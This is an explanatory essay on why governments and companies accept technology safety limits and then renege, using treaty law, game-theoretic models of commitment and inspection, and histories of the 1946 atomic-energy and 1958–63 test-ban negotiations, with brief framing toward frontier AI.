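# Why states and firms agree to technology safety limits and then withdraw: reneging in repeated negotiations, and what it means for advanced AI

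## From agreement in principle to binding force: the steps at which parties withdraw

Under an international limit on a technology, states refrain from something they could otherwise do, such as testing a weapon, keeping a pathogen or burning a dirty fuel. Governments accept such limits in stages, often over many years. A delegation may accept a goal, then a method of inspection, then a complete draft, before any of it legally binds the country. This is agreement in principle, and stepping back from it at a later round is reneging. For example, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, backed a charge on ships' emissions in April 2025. That October they voted 57 to 49 to postpone its adoption for a year, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). Companies also make safety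 promises and withdraw them. The pattern matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because many of the limits proposed for it are still promises.

A limit normally passes through a mandate to negotiate, technical agreement, an approved draft, an adoption vote, signature, ratification, entry into force, compliance and, in some cases, exit. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, concluded in 1969, sets out the general law behind these steps. Article numbers below refer to the Convention, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's 1980 edition.

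### Before anyone signs

Governments begin by giving some body a mandate to negotiate. At the International Maritime Organization, member states can raise the need for a new treaty or an amendment in any of the main committees. A mandate doesn't oblige any government to accept the outcome, and a government that regrets the mandate can keep negotiating and object to every proposal.

Experts then settle what to measure and how to check it. For ships, this meant choosing a unit (grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of fuel energy) and a scheme for certifying fuels. Ministers can still reject what their experts worked out without breaking any rule, though they lose the work and perhaps some standing with the other delegations.

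Next, a committee of government delegates approves a draft and circulates it. Approval only sends the text to a later vote. On the day the shipping draft was approved, the IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, was already asking members to "create the conditions for successful adoption", the IMO reported. A state that supported the draft can vote against it months later without breaching the law of treaties, because the first legal duty towards a treaty normally arises only with signature.

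### The adoption vote

Adoption fixes the wording. How many opponents it takes to stop a text depends on the decision rule.

Under a consensus rule, the meeting adopts a text if no delegation formally objects. InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, defines a formal objection as an oral or written statement telling the meeting that a delegation objects to the proposed decision. A delegation with doubts can therefore let a text pass by staying silent, and a single delegation can block it by objecting. In March 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference whose rules required consensus. Some delegations argued that three objectors could not prevent consensus when nearly everyone else agreed, but the conference President ruled that there was no consensus. A few days later the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions,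 as *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts. Adoption by the Assembly did not bind the objectors, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent.

A weapons limit has little effect if the main owners of the weapon don't join it, which is one reason to seek consensus even where a vote is available. Prizeman (2026), writing for the UN's disarmament office, notes that disarmament talks under UN auspices have traditionally sought consensus whatever the body's formal rules.

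Where states do vote, the default at an international conference is two thirds of those present and voting (Article 9), though the same majority may choose another rule. Organisations often have their own rules. IMO, in its FAQ on the shipping framework, describes two thresholds for the same text. An ordinary committee decision requires a simple majority of member states present and voting. Adopting an amendment to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, requires two thirds of the treaty's parties present and voting, and on air pollution only the 108 parties to the relevant annex can vote. Abstentions count for neither side. If all 108 voted, an amendment would need 72 votes, so 37 parties could block it. A draft can therefore win approval by a narrow majority and later fail at adoption even if no government has changed its mind.

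### Signature and the duty that comes with it

After a treaty's text is adopted, states sign it. In most modern multilateral treaties this is a "simple" signature, subject to later ratification. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes a simple signature as a sign of willingness to continue the treaty-making process, not as consent to be bound.

Signature does have one legal effect. Under Article 18, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". The same duty falls on a state that has consented to be bound and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, unless the wait is unduly long. This is much less than a duty to obey the treaty. A signatory to a cap on some activity may probably keep exceeding the cap for now, but it may not do something that would make the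 cap pointless by the time it takes effect. The line between the two is easy to dispute.

A signatory can also end the duty on its own. Article 18 applies only until the state has "made its intention clear not to become a party", and it requires no waiting period, grounds or particular form of notice, so a government willing to bear the publicity can withdraw at this stage by letter. *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a United Nations handbook for treaty drafters, cites as examples the notifications by the United States and Israel concerning the International Criminal Court.

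### Ratification and entry into force

Ratification is the act by which a state tells the others that it consents to be bound. The decision now moves from diplomats to national institutions, in many countries the legislature. According to the United Nations, the gap between signature and ratification gives states time to win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty requires. The practice originated when messages travelled slowly, as a way for a government to check that its envoy had not exceeded his instructions. A state that signs but never ratifies owes the others only the Article 18 duty.

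A treaty may not enter into force as soon as a state ratifies it. Its text usually sets the condition, often a number of ratifications and sometimes a share of an industry. The founding terms of the International Copper Study Group, for example, required acceptance by states with at least 80 per cent of the trade in copper. If a treaty sets no condition, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound (Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). Demanding conditions protect early ratifiers from being bound while their main rivals are not, but they also let a few states delay the treaty for everyone else by not ratifying.

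Governments were slow to accept amendments to existing treaties, and the IMO solved this by changing the default. Under the older procedure, explicit acceptance, an amendment took effect only after a share of the parties, usually two thirds, had formally accepted it. IMO's *Conventions*, a guide to how the agency makes its treaties, records that none of the amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety of life at sea adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever received enough acceptances.

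Under tacit acceptance, a party accepts an amendment by not objecting to it. An adopted MARPOL amendment is accepted after at least ten months unless it is opposed by at least a third of the parties, or by parties whose merchant fleets together make up at least half of world tonnage. Six months later it binds every party except those that formally objected. If all 108 parties to the air-pollution annex are counted, 36 objections would defeat an amendment, as would far fewer from states with very large fleets.

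Under explicit acceptance a government could avoid an amendment by doing nothing, but under tacit acceptance it must object by a deadline and under its own name. Opponents therefore have more reason to fight an amendment at the adoption vote, or to fight over which acceptance procedure applies. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, reported that many states supported a proposal to use explicit acceptance for the shipping framework, while others insisted on the usual tacit procedure.

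### Compliance and exit

Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith (Article 26) and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (Article 27). But the IMO, for example, cannot enforce its own conventions. Governments do that by policing the ships that fly their flags and inspecting foreign ships in their ports.

The general remedy for a serious breach is that the other parties may stop complying too. Under Article 60, if one side materially breaches a two-party treaty, the other may suspend or end it. In a treaty with many parties, the others may suspend or end it by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the party in breach.

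Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can lawfully leave a treaty by following its withdrawal clause or by getting the consent of all the other parties (Article 54). If the treaty has no such clause, a party has no right to leave unless the parties intended one or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice (Article 56).

Backing out of a treaty has almost no legal consequences before signature, slight ones before ratification, and substantial ones only once the treaty is in force. A government with doubts therefore has a legal reason to leave early. The political consequences don't necessarily follow the same pattern, since voting publicly against a popular text can hurt a government more politically than quietly never submitting a ratification bill.

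A hypothetical case shows how reneging, non-compliance and exit differ. Twelve coastal states negotiate a treaty that limits each of them to ten deep-sea mining machines. If one of them, Avaria, accepts the draft in spring but votes against it in autumn, or signs the treaty but never ratifies it, Avaria has reneged on a limit that never bound it. If Avaria ratifies, the treaty enters into force, and inspectors then find fourteen machines where Avaria declared ten, Avaria is in non-compliance because it has breached a binding rule. If Avaria instead gives notice, keeps to ten machines until the notice period ends and then launches four more, it has exited the treaty lawfully.

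Avaria may end up with fourteen machines in every case, but the risk to its neighbours depends on how it withdraws. If Avaria reneges, they find out before the treaty restricts them. If it exits, they can prepare during the notice period. If it stays in the treaty but doesn't comply, they may keep restraining themselves until they discover the violation, a delay called the detection lag.

### Why a party might leave a deal that benefits it

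The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model from game theory, shows how two parties can both want a limit and still fail to keep one. Each chooses to restrain itself or to race, and neither can rely on the other's choice. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

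If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining itself and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 3 each.

Signing a treaty does not change these payoffs unless something penalizes racing. A guaranteed penalty of more than 2 would make restraint the better choice whatever the other party did, since racing alone would then yield less than 3 and a mutual race less than 0. The remedy in Article 60 instead lets the victim of a breach start racing too, which raises the victim's payoff from 0 to 1 and cuts the cheat's from 5 to 1. That threat deters cheating only if the would-be cheat expects to be discovered fairly soon and cares about later payoffs. The weight that parties give to their later dealings is called the shadow of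 the future.

The table also assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, which may not hold in a given negotiation. If one party would rather race than live under any limit, the table does not describe their situation.

### How a company's promise differs

A company's safety promise does not go through most of these steps. The Vienna Convention covers treaties between states, and no legislature ratifies a firm's policy. Executives or a board write the policy and can revise it at will, so a firm can go back on a promise and withdraw from it in a single edit. If Avaria's mining company had announced a ceiling of ten machines and later raised it to twenty, nobody could call the fourteenth machine a breach of the policy then in place.

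Outsiders can hold the company to its promise in only a few ways. Its reputation may suffer if customers, staff or investors notice the change and care about it. A customer or a government may have written the promise into a contract. Or a legislature may later make the promise law, after which the company can no longer rewrite it.

### The explanations

Researchers and negotiators account for reneging in several ways, which can overlap in a single case:

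- No one can guarantee that a rival will keep the deal, so each party fears being the one that restrains itself alone.
- Inspection would expose secrets worth more to a party than the limit is.
- Governments accept terms that their legislatures or successors then refuse.
- Opponents use the time between rounds to change other states' votes.
- Some parties negotiate without ever intending to be bound.
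- On the opposing view, most parties mean to comply, and practical help and clear rules matter more than threats.

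## Explanation one: no one can guarantee that a rival will keep the deal

On this view, parties withdraw from limits they would like everyone to keep, because a rival's promise today cannot remove its reasons to cheat later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A government that expects this problem has reason to withdraw before the limit binds it, even if it wanted the limit all along.

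A promise is credible only if breaking it would hurt the person who made it. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrates this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will talk to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but both men know that once he is free he will have every reason to talk. Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper something to blackmail him with, such as a confession to a crime of his own, so that talking would hurt the victim too.

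*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) applies this reasoning to states. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is that a settlement may give one state a reason to renege later, so its rival won't accept it now. An arms race raises the same question, because both sides pay for weapons that they could have agreed not to buy.

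Fearon argued that a proper explanation of war has to identify why a particular party would do better by breaking its word in the case at hand. Many scholars had explained war by the absence of a world government that could enforce agreements, but that absence is constant, and states keep many agreements anyway.

### How soon the others must discover a violation

For a technology limit, part of the answer is arithmetic. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two parties chose once between restraint and racing. Suppose they now face the same choice every quarter, and let:

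- T be the quarterly payoff to a party that races while the other restrains itself;
- R be the payoff to each when both restrain themselves;
- P be the payoff to each when both race;
- δ (delta) be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff that arrives next quarter;
- k be the detection lag in quarters.

Suppose also that once the victim discovers a violation, both sides race for good. A party that keeps the limit gets R every quarter, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A party that cheats gets T for k quarters and P in every quarter after that, which is worth

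[T(1 − δ^k) + P·δ^k] / (1 − δ).

Keeping the limit is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), or

**δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

The left side is the weight that a party considering cheating gives to what happens after it is discovered. The right side compares the party's gain from each quarter of cheating with its later loss from being discovered.

With the earlier payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9 per quarter, a detection lag of six quarters gives 0.9^6 = 0.53, so keeping the limit is the better choice. A lag of seven quarters gives 0.48, so cheating is better. The total payoff is 30 for keeping the limit, 28.7 for cheating with a six-quarter lag, and 30.9 for cheating with a seven-quarter lag. The limit therefore holds only if inspectors can find a violation within a year and a half.

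| Case | (T − R)/(T − P) | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| Base case, δ = 0.9 | 0.5 | 6 quarters |
| More patient parties, δ = 0.95 | 0.5 | 13 quarters |
| Less patient parties, δ = 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 quarters |
| More lucrative cheating, T = 9 | 0.75 | 2 quarters |
| Costlier race, P = 0 | 0.4 | 8 quarters |

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived the same condition in continuous time and added that it must hold for each party. If the base-case deal gave one side 4 and the other 2, instead of 3 each, the favoured side would keep the deal even if detecting a violation took thirteen quarters, but the other side would keep it only if detection took no more than two. An unequal limit therefore needs much faster detection than an equal one, because the party with the worse terms has less to lose when the deal collapses.

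### When retaliation comes too late

The formula assumes that the victim can wipe out the cheat's advantage by racing too, which may be false. Suppose Avaria, the coastal state from the deep-sea mining example, runs hidden machines until it has emptied the richest deposit on the seabed. Its neighbours can launch their own machines when they find out, but by then that ore will be gone.

Let W be the cheater's quarterly payoff after discovery. Cheating is then worth, per quarter, a weighted average of T and W. If W is at least as large as R, that average is above R for every δ below 1, so cheating is worth more than restraint however patient the party is. Patience can even increase the total gain from cheating. Suppose W = 3.5 and cheating is discovered after one quarter. At δ = 0.9, cheating is worth 36.5 and keeping the limit is worth 30. At δ = 0.99, the values are 351.5 and 300, because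 a more patient party puts more value on a permanent lead. Fearon noted the same problem in civil wars, where a faction that seizes the state can permanently weaken its opponents and leave them nothing to retaliate with.

Power can also shift without any cheating, and the expectation of a shift is enough to stop a deal. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a post on the political science blog Political Violence at a Glance, describes a rising state that would like to guarantee it won't exploit its future strength and a declining state that would like to accept. Both know the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

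Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be for bargaining to fail. In the model, two states divide a stream of benefits each period. Either can attack at any time, which settles who gets the rest of the stream but destroys part of it. State A is weak now and will soon be strong. To prevent an attack in the meantime, A must offer B at least as much as B expects to get by fighting. A can offer all of today's benefits and some of tomorrow's, but it can't credibly promise to keep less tomorrow than it could then win by force. If today's benefits and the credible part of the promise add up to less than B expects from attacking, B attacks. More generally, bargaining fails when the shift in power within one period exceeds the surplus, which is what remains of the whole stream after subtracting what each side could secure on its own.

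In an invented example, the benefits are 1 per period and δ is 0.95, so the whole stream is worth 20. War destroys a fifth of it, leaving 16. A has a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 60% chance from the next period on. If B fights now, it expects 70% of 16, or 11.2. If B waits, the most it can get is everything today and then 52% of the remaining 19, because A will insist on the 48% that it could get by force. That comes to 10.9, so B fights. If A's chances rose only to 50%, B could get as much as 12.4 by waiting, and a peaceful deal would be possible.

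Powell showed that the same logic applies when a concession shifts the balance of power, as when a state gives up strategic territory and then faces an adversary who can demand more. A weapons limit often requires such concessions. A state that hands over its weapons before it can check on its rival weakens its position in every later round. Splitting the concession into small steps reduces the danger, because each step shifts power by less than the surplus from continuing the deal. Some concessions, such as revealing how a weapon works, are hard to split and impossible to take back.

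### Holding out first, enforcing later

In practice, the parties also disagree over which of many possible limits to adopt. Fearon's 1998 article combines this problem with that of enforcing the deal in a two-phase model. Two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. In the first phase, each holds out for its favourite, and both are worse off than under either deal until one concedes. In the second, they play the repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal.

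How states behave in the first phase depends on what they expect in the second. If neither deal is enforceable, they have no reason to bargain seriously. A state may hold out forever, or concede everything at once because it doesn't mean to comply. If only one deal is enforceable, they have nothing to bargain over. If both are, the states compete over which to adopt, because the winner gets better terms for a long time.

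This produces the article's main result. A long shadow of the future makes a deal easier to enforce, but it also makes good terms more valuable and waiting for them less painful, so both sides hold out longer. In the model, the average delay is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]),

where x − y is the gap between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement, and r is the yearly discount rate (a low r means patience). In Fearon's own example the gap is 1, each state loses 5 a year and r is 10%. The average delay is then one year, and the states agree within a year about 63% of the time. If r falls to 5%, the same formula gives an average of two years and a 39% chance of agreement in the first.

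These figures describe the slowest of the model's equilibria, and the model allows only two deals. Standard bargaining theory predicts that the parties would agree at once if they could choose any compromise between those deals and knew each other's preferences. Long delays can return when each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because each can then hold out to show that it is able to wait.

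The model implies that, in talks held over many rounds, governments give up little by accepting goals and frameworks when nobody expects enforcement. Their acceptance is therefore weak evidence of what they will do later. Resistance should grow as negotiators add inspectors and penalties, because governments then expect the terms to be enforced. A government that steps back in a late round may therefore believe that the limit will work, and want better terms before it has to live under them. Its demands can help distinguish this motive from fear of cheating. A government that fears cheating should ask for faster detection, or for its rivals to move first, while one holding out for better terms should ask for a higher quota or an exemption.

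Negotiators should also delay less when waiting hurts them more. Fearon recounts that in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, the key concessions came only just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. Deadlines that the negotiators had set for themselves had little effect. In talks among many states, a state that holds out also risks the others making a deal without it, but that threat is weak against a state whose absence would make the limit pointless.

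### Does accepting a deal invite further demands?

The two-phase model omits an old argument for backing out. Accepting terms may reveal weakness, and a rival who sees it may reopen the deal and ask for more. Pericles warned the Athenians of this, and Schelling worried that a side that yielded once could not convince anyone it wouldn't yield again.

*Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) tested the argument in a model where the proposer may withdraw an offer after the other side has accepted it. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. War would cost A 0.1. It would cost B either 0.1 or 0.3, and only B knows which. A low-cost B will let A have up to 0.6, and a high-cost B up to 0.8. If A thinks B is more likely than not to be the high-cost type, its best demand is 0.8, which risks war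 if B is the low-cost type. When B accepts, A learns that B is the high-cost type. But A gains nothing by reopening the deal, because a high-cost B would not concede more than 0.8. Fey and colleagues found that, with two possible types and some cost to delay, being able to retract an accepted offer did not change the outcome.

They found more delay when accepting an offer was final but the proposer could make a new one after a refusal. In that case, some high-cost responders rejected the first offer and accepted the second. The effect faded as the parties became more patient.

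The model applies only partly to technology limits because it assumes that only A's beliefs change between rounds and that B's secret is about the cost of fighting. In rental markets, the secret is instead how much the tenant values the property. A tenant who readily accepts the rent reveals that he would pay more, and the landlord raises it the next year. Fey and colleagues note that this does distort bargaining, because tenants who foresee the increase become reluctant to accept. A state that quickly agrees to a limit may likewise reveal how little it needs the technology and invite a stricter limit.

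If the secret is how much a side would lose without a deal, acceptance alone gives nobody a reason to reopen the terms. A historian explaining a reversal should then look for something that changed between the rounds, such as the balance of power, the losses from waiting or the government in office.

### The atomic energy talks of 1946

The UN's first attempt to control atomic weapons shows how fear of moving first can block a limit even after experts have found it workable. In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission made up of the Security Council's eleven members plus Canada. It asked the Commission for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and to protect states that complied from those that cheated.

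Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented his government's plan on 14 June. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, from uranium mining onwards, and would license and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the control system was working.

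Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention that banned the production and use of atomic weapons, and destroy their stocks within three months of its entry into force. They would work out methods of control later. The Security Council veto would stay.

The Commission's scientific and technical committee, which included Soviet and Polish members, reported in September. It unanimously found no scientific evidence that effective control was technically impossible, and it did not address the political question. In mid-December the General Assembly unanimously endorsed a ban on atomic weapons and an international inspection system. By then the Soviet Union and the United States had accepted the goal and the finding that control was technically feasible.

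They still had no order of steps that both could trust, because each government was asking the other to go first and rely on a promise that would be easy to break afterwards. Under Gromyko's sequence, the United States would give up its bombs before it could reliably tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would open its mines and laboratories and halt its programme while the United States kept its bombs. If Washington then stopped halfway, the Soviet Union would have no bomb and would already have revealed its secrets.

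The dispute over the veto had the same structure. Baruch wanted a penalty that the guilty party could not block, because a credible commitment requires one. But the Soviet Union expected to be in the minority in most UN votes, so it saw the proposal as giving a majority friendly to Washington control over punishment. Removing the veto would have made Soviet promises more believable to the Americans, but the proposal made the Soviets more doubtful of American restraint.

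A neutral way of choosing who went first would not have helped much either. Powell points out that in disputes where one side must get everything, both sides would do better to draw lots than to fight, but the loser of the draw has no reason to respect the result.

On 30 December the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report that followed the American plan. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and no treaty followed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

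The main evidence the talks offer for the commitment view is what the parties argued about. They shared a technical finding that control was feasible, and they spent months on who would be exposed, when, and who could punish whom. Yet the Soviet Union never accepted the American text, so it withdrew only from the goal and the technical finding. It may also have preferred a bomb of its own to any limit on offer. Its first experimental reactor began working on 25 December, five days before the vote. A government with that preference has no commitment problem, because it isn't giving up a deal it wants. The public record of the talks would look much the same whether or not the Soviet Union wanted a deal.

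### What would count against the theory

Critics can fairly object that someone always fears cheating, so an analyst can find a commitment problem behind any failure after the fact. Powell himself warned that the concept becomes a catch-all label if cases share nothing except the lack of an enforcer. Gartzke (1999) went further in *War Is in the Error Term*, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a given dispute ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

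The best reply is for an analyst to commit, before a vote, to estimates of the detection lag, the gain from cheating, how the victims could respond and how far power is about to shift. If the restraint condition holds comfortably for every major party and no large shift is coming, then under the theory, fear of cheating shouldn't cause the deal to fail. Repeated withdrawals from limits of that kind would count against the theory, as would finding that withdrawals are at least as common when detection is fast as when it is slow. Gartzke's point still applies to single cases, which is a reason to compare many.

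If leaders are caught in a commitment problem, their private records should also show that they regret it and are looking for better ways to monitor each other. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, was instead holding out for better terms. In Fearon's account, he supported a 1955 proposal for mutual aerial inspection chiefly to deflect public pressure for arms control. In a memo that June, Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return.

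Later agreements fit the theory better. The superpowers argued for six years about a complete ban on nuclear tests, mainly about on-site inspections. In 1963 they agreed on a partial ban. Its central element was an end to testing in the atmosphere, which each side could monitor for itself. Reconnaissance satellites then made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles, and the hard questions in those talks became which missiles to count and who would back down. The two-phase model predicts this sequence, with serious bargaining starting once monitoring is feasible.

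Studies of completed negotiations often find little fear of cheating. Putnam and Bayne, whom Fearon cites, found little sign of it at the 1978 Bonn economic summit. This is weak evidence against the theory, because governments that expect a deal to be unenforceable may never start serious talks. A fair test has to cover a whole field over time, including the limits that nobody tried to negotiate.

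The Soviet refusal of on-site inspections is harder to classify. Inspections would have shortened the time needed to detect cheating, so a government worried only about American cheating should have welcomed them. Fearon treats the refusal as a further commitment problem, since Moscow did not trust American promises that inspectors wouldn't spy. That reading keeps the case within the theory, but it applies the term "commitment problem" too broadly, as Powell warned against doing. The Soviet leadership objected to what inspectors would see, even if the United States kept to the limit.

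## Explanation two: inspection reveals more than the limit is worth

Inspectors who check a limit also see things that have nothing to do with it. A team searching a base for banned missiles can learn where the base's air defences are weak, and a team searching a drug factory for germ weapons can learn how the company grows its cultures. On this view, a government may want a limit and trust its rivals to keep it, but still refuse inspections because it would lose more from what the inspectors learn than it would gain from the limit.

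Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, developed this view into a formal theory. They argue that the first explanation, fear of secret cheating, cannot be the whole reason states fail to limit their weapons, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival look wherever it likes. Few states offer this, they say, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees. They call this a commitment problem too, but more inspection makes it worse while easing the fear of secret cheating.

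### Two requirements that can conflict

An inspected limit must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of inspection, because the chance of catching a violation must be high enough that cheating isn't worth the risk. The security requirement sets a maximum, because inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting the information, in an attack or an arms race, than by keeping the deal.

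A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two can conflict. Suppose a neighbour wants to check that Avaria, the coastal state from the earlier examples, is keeping a limit. Let:

- m be the chance that the neighbour discovers a violation by any means;
- u be the chance that it would do so without inspectors, using satellites and spies;
- G be Avaria's gain from an undiscovered violation, and L its loss from a discovered one;
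- D be what the deal is worth to the neighbour;
- s be what the neighbour could gain by exploiting the inspectors' information, for each unit that they add to the chance of discovery.

Cheating does not pay if mL ≥ (1 − m)G, which means that m must be at least G/(G + L). The neighbour prefers to keep the deal if s(m − u) ≤ D, which means that m can be at most u + D/s. A deal is possible only if

**G/(G + L) ≤ u + D/s.**

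| Case | Minimum m | Maximum m | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: G = 3, L = 7, D = 8, s = 20, u = 0 | 30% | 40% | Yes |
| More secrets at the inspected sites: s = 40 | 30% | 20% | No |
| The same secrets, but satellites help: s = 40, u = 0.2 | 30% | 40% | Yes |
| More lucrative cheating: G = 7, s = 20, u = 0 | 50% | 40% | No |

In the second case, a 20% chance of discovery is safe for Avaria but too low to deter it from cheating. A 30% chance would deter it but isn't safe, and a 25% chance is neither safe nor enough to deter it. Satellites make a deal possible in the third case because they raise the neighbour's chances of discovering violations without anyone entering Avaria's ports. If satellites alone found 30% of violations, the neighbour wouldn't need inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement without inspectors a closed deal and one with inspectors an open deal.

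If inspectors could learn nothing except whether Avaria was complying, s would be zero and there would be no maximum. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is then always possible, no matter how tempting a violation is or how slow the response to it. Under perfect inspection, a cheat gains no more than it would by arming without a deal, because its rival finds out just as soon. Neither side risks anything by agreeing, and both save the cost of an arms race.

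Their model runs over many periods. In each one, a state that tries to arm pays a cost k and succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. A closed deal is possible if

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k,**

where δ is again the discount factor, S is what the two sides together save by having a deal, W is the value to the cheat of being newly armed, and V is what it would get if the deal collapsed. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most that the other state can offer for compliance, weighted by the chance that a cheat will lose it. An open deal must meet a similar condition, with a higher τ, as well as the security requirement.

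A limit needs closer monitoring the faster a state could arm and the more arming would shift the balance of power. A ban on all nuclear warheads, for example, needs closer monitoring than a cap of a hundred. How much inspectors need to see also depends on the activity being banned. They would visit a few large reactors and enrichment plants to check a ban on producing bomb material, but they might have to search many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into weapons, because that work can be a small operation that looks like ordinary explosives testing.

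This suggests why a government might accept verification in principle and later refuse it. A declaration that inspectors will check a limit leaves open how many will come, where they may go and how much notice they must give, so each delegation can endorse it with a different level of inspection in mind. Once negotiators write down the procedures, military staffs and weapons laboratories can work out what a visit to each site would expose. The two sides may discover only then that the least inspection one will accept is more than the other will allow.

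### Warships, palaces and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three arms races. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain opposed inspections because they would have exposed how far its stocks of war material had run down, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

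After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq blocked inspectors almost exclusively at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's safety, such as his palaces and the Special Security Office. That office guarded Saddam, but it was also responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programmes, so inspectors needed access to it. At the time, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials read its obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

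The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how inspections can be designed to reveal less. The missiles were carried on mobile launchers, which satellites could miss. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round, the United States proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but reveal no technical details of the others. Each visit would therefore expose less, and the two governments signed.

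Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three arms races account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't show how much of this spending an agreement would have prevented.

### The test-ban talks, 1958 to 1963

The nuclear test ban negotiations are a closer match to reneging, because the parties accepted a control system in principle and then spent years arguing over its procedures. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) gives the most detailed technical history. The Soviet Union had long refused to admit inspectors before a treaty committed the West to anything, arguing that they would spy. In 1957, under growing public alarm about radioactive fallout, it agreed to control posts on its territory.

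The difficulty was underground testing. A deeply buried explosion releases no debris into the air, so other countries can detect it only through seismic waves, which can look like those of an earthquake. When experts from both blocs met in Geneva on 1 July 1958, they had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tons of TNT.

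The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of explosions of one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographic stations, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. In August the experts agreed on a similar system, and the N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* gave the total as 170 to 180 posts.

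The experts estimated, in a report quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, that seismographs could not distinguish 20 to 100 continental earthquakes a year from explosions of about five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit these sites and search 40 to 80 square miles each time. The experts did not settle who would order a visit. Western delegates wanted a visit for every suspicious event that remained unidentified, while Soviet delegates wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

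#### New data and muffled explosions

Formal negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, just after the United States had carried out Hardtack II, a further series of underground tests in Nevada. On 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that, based on these tests, the number of earthquakes resembling an explosion of a given size appeared to be ten to fifteen times higher than the experts had thought. The experts' network would reach its 90% identification rate at about 20 kilotons, instead of five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China alone would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

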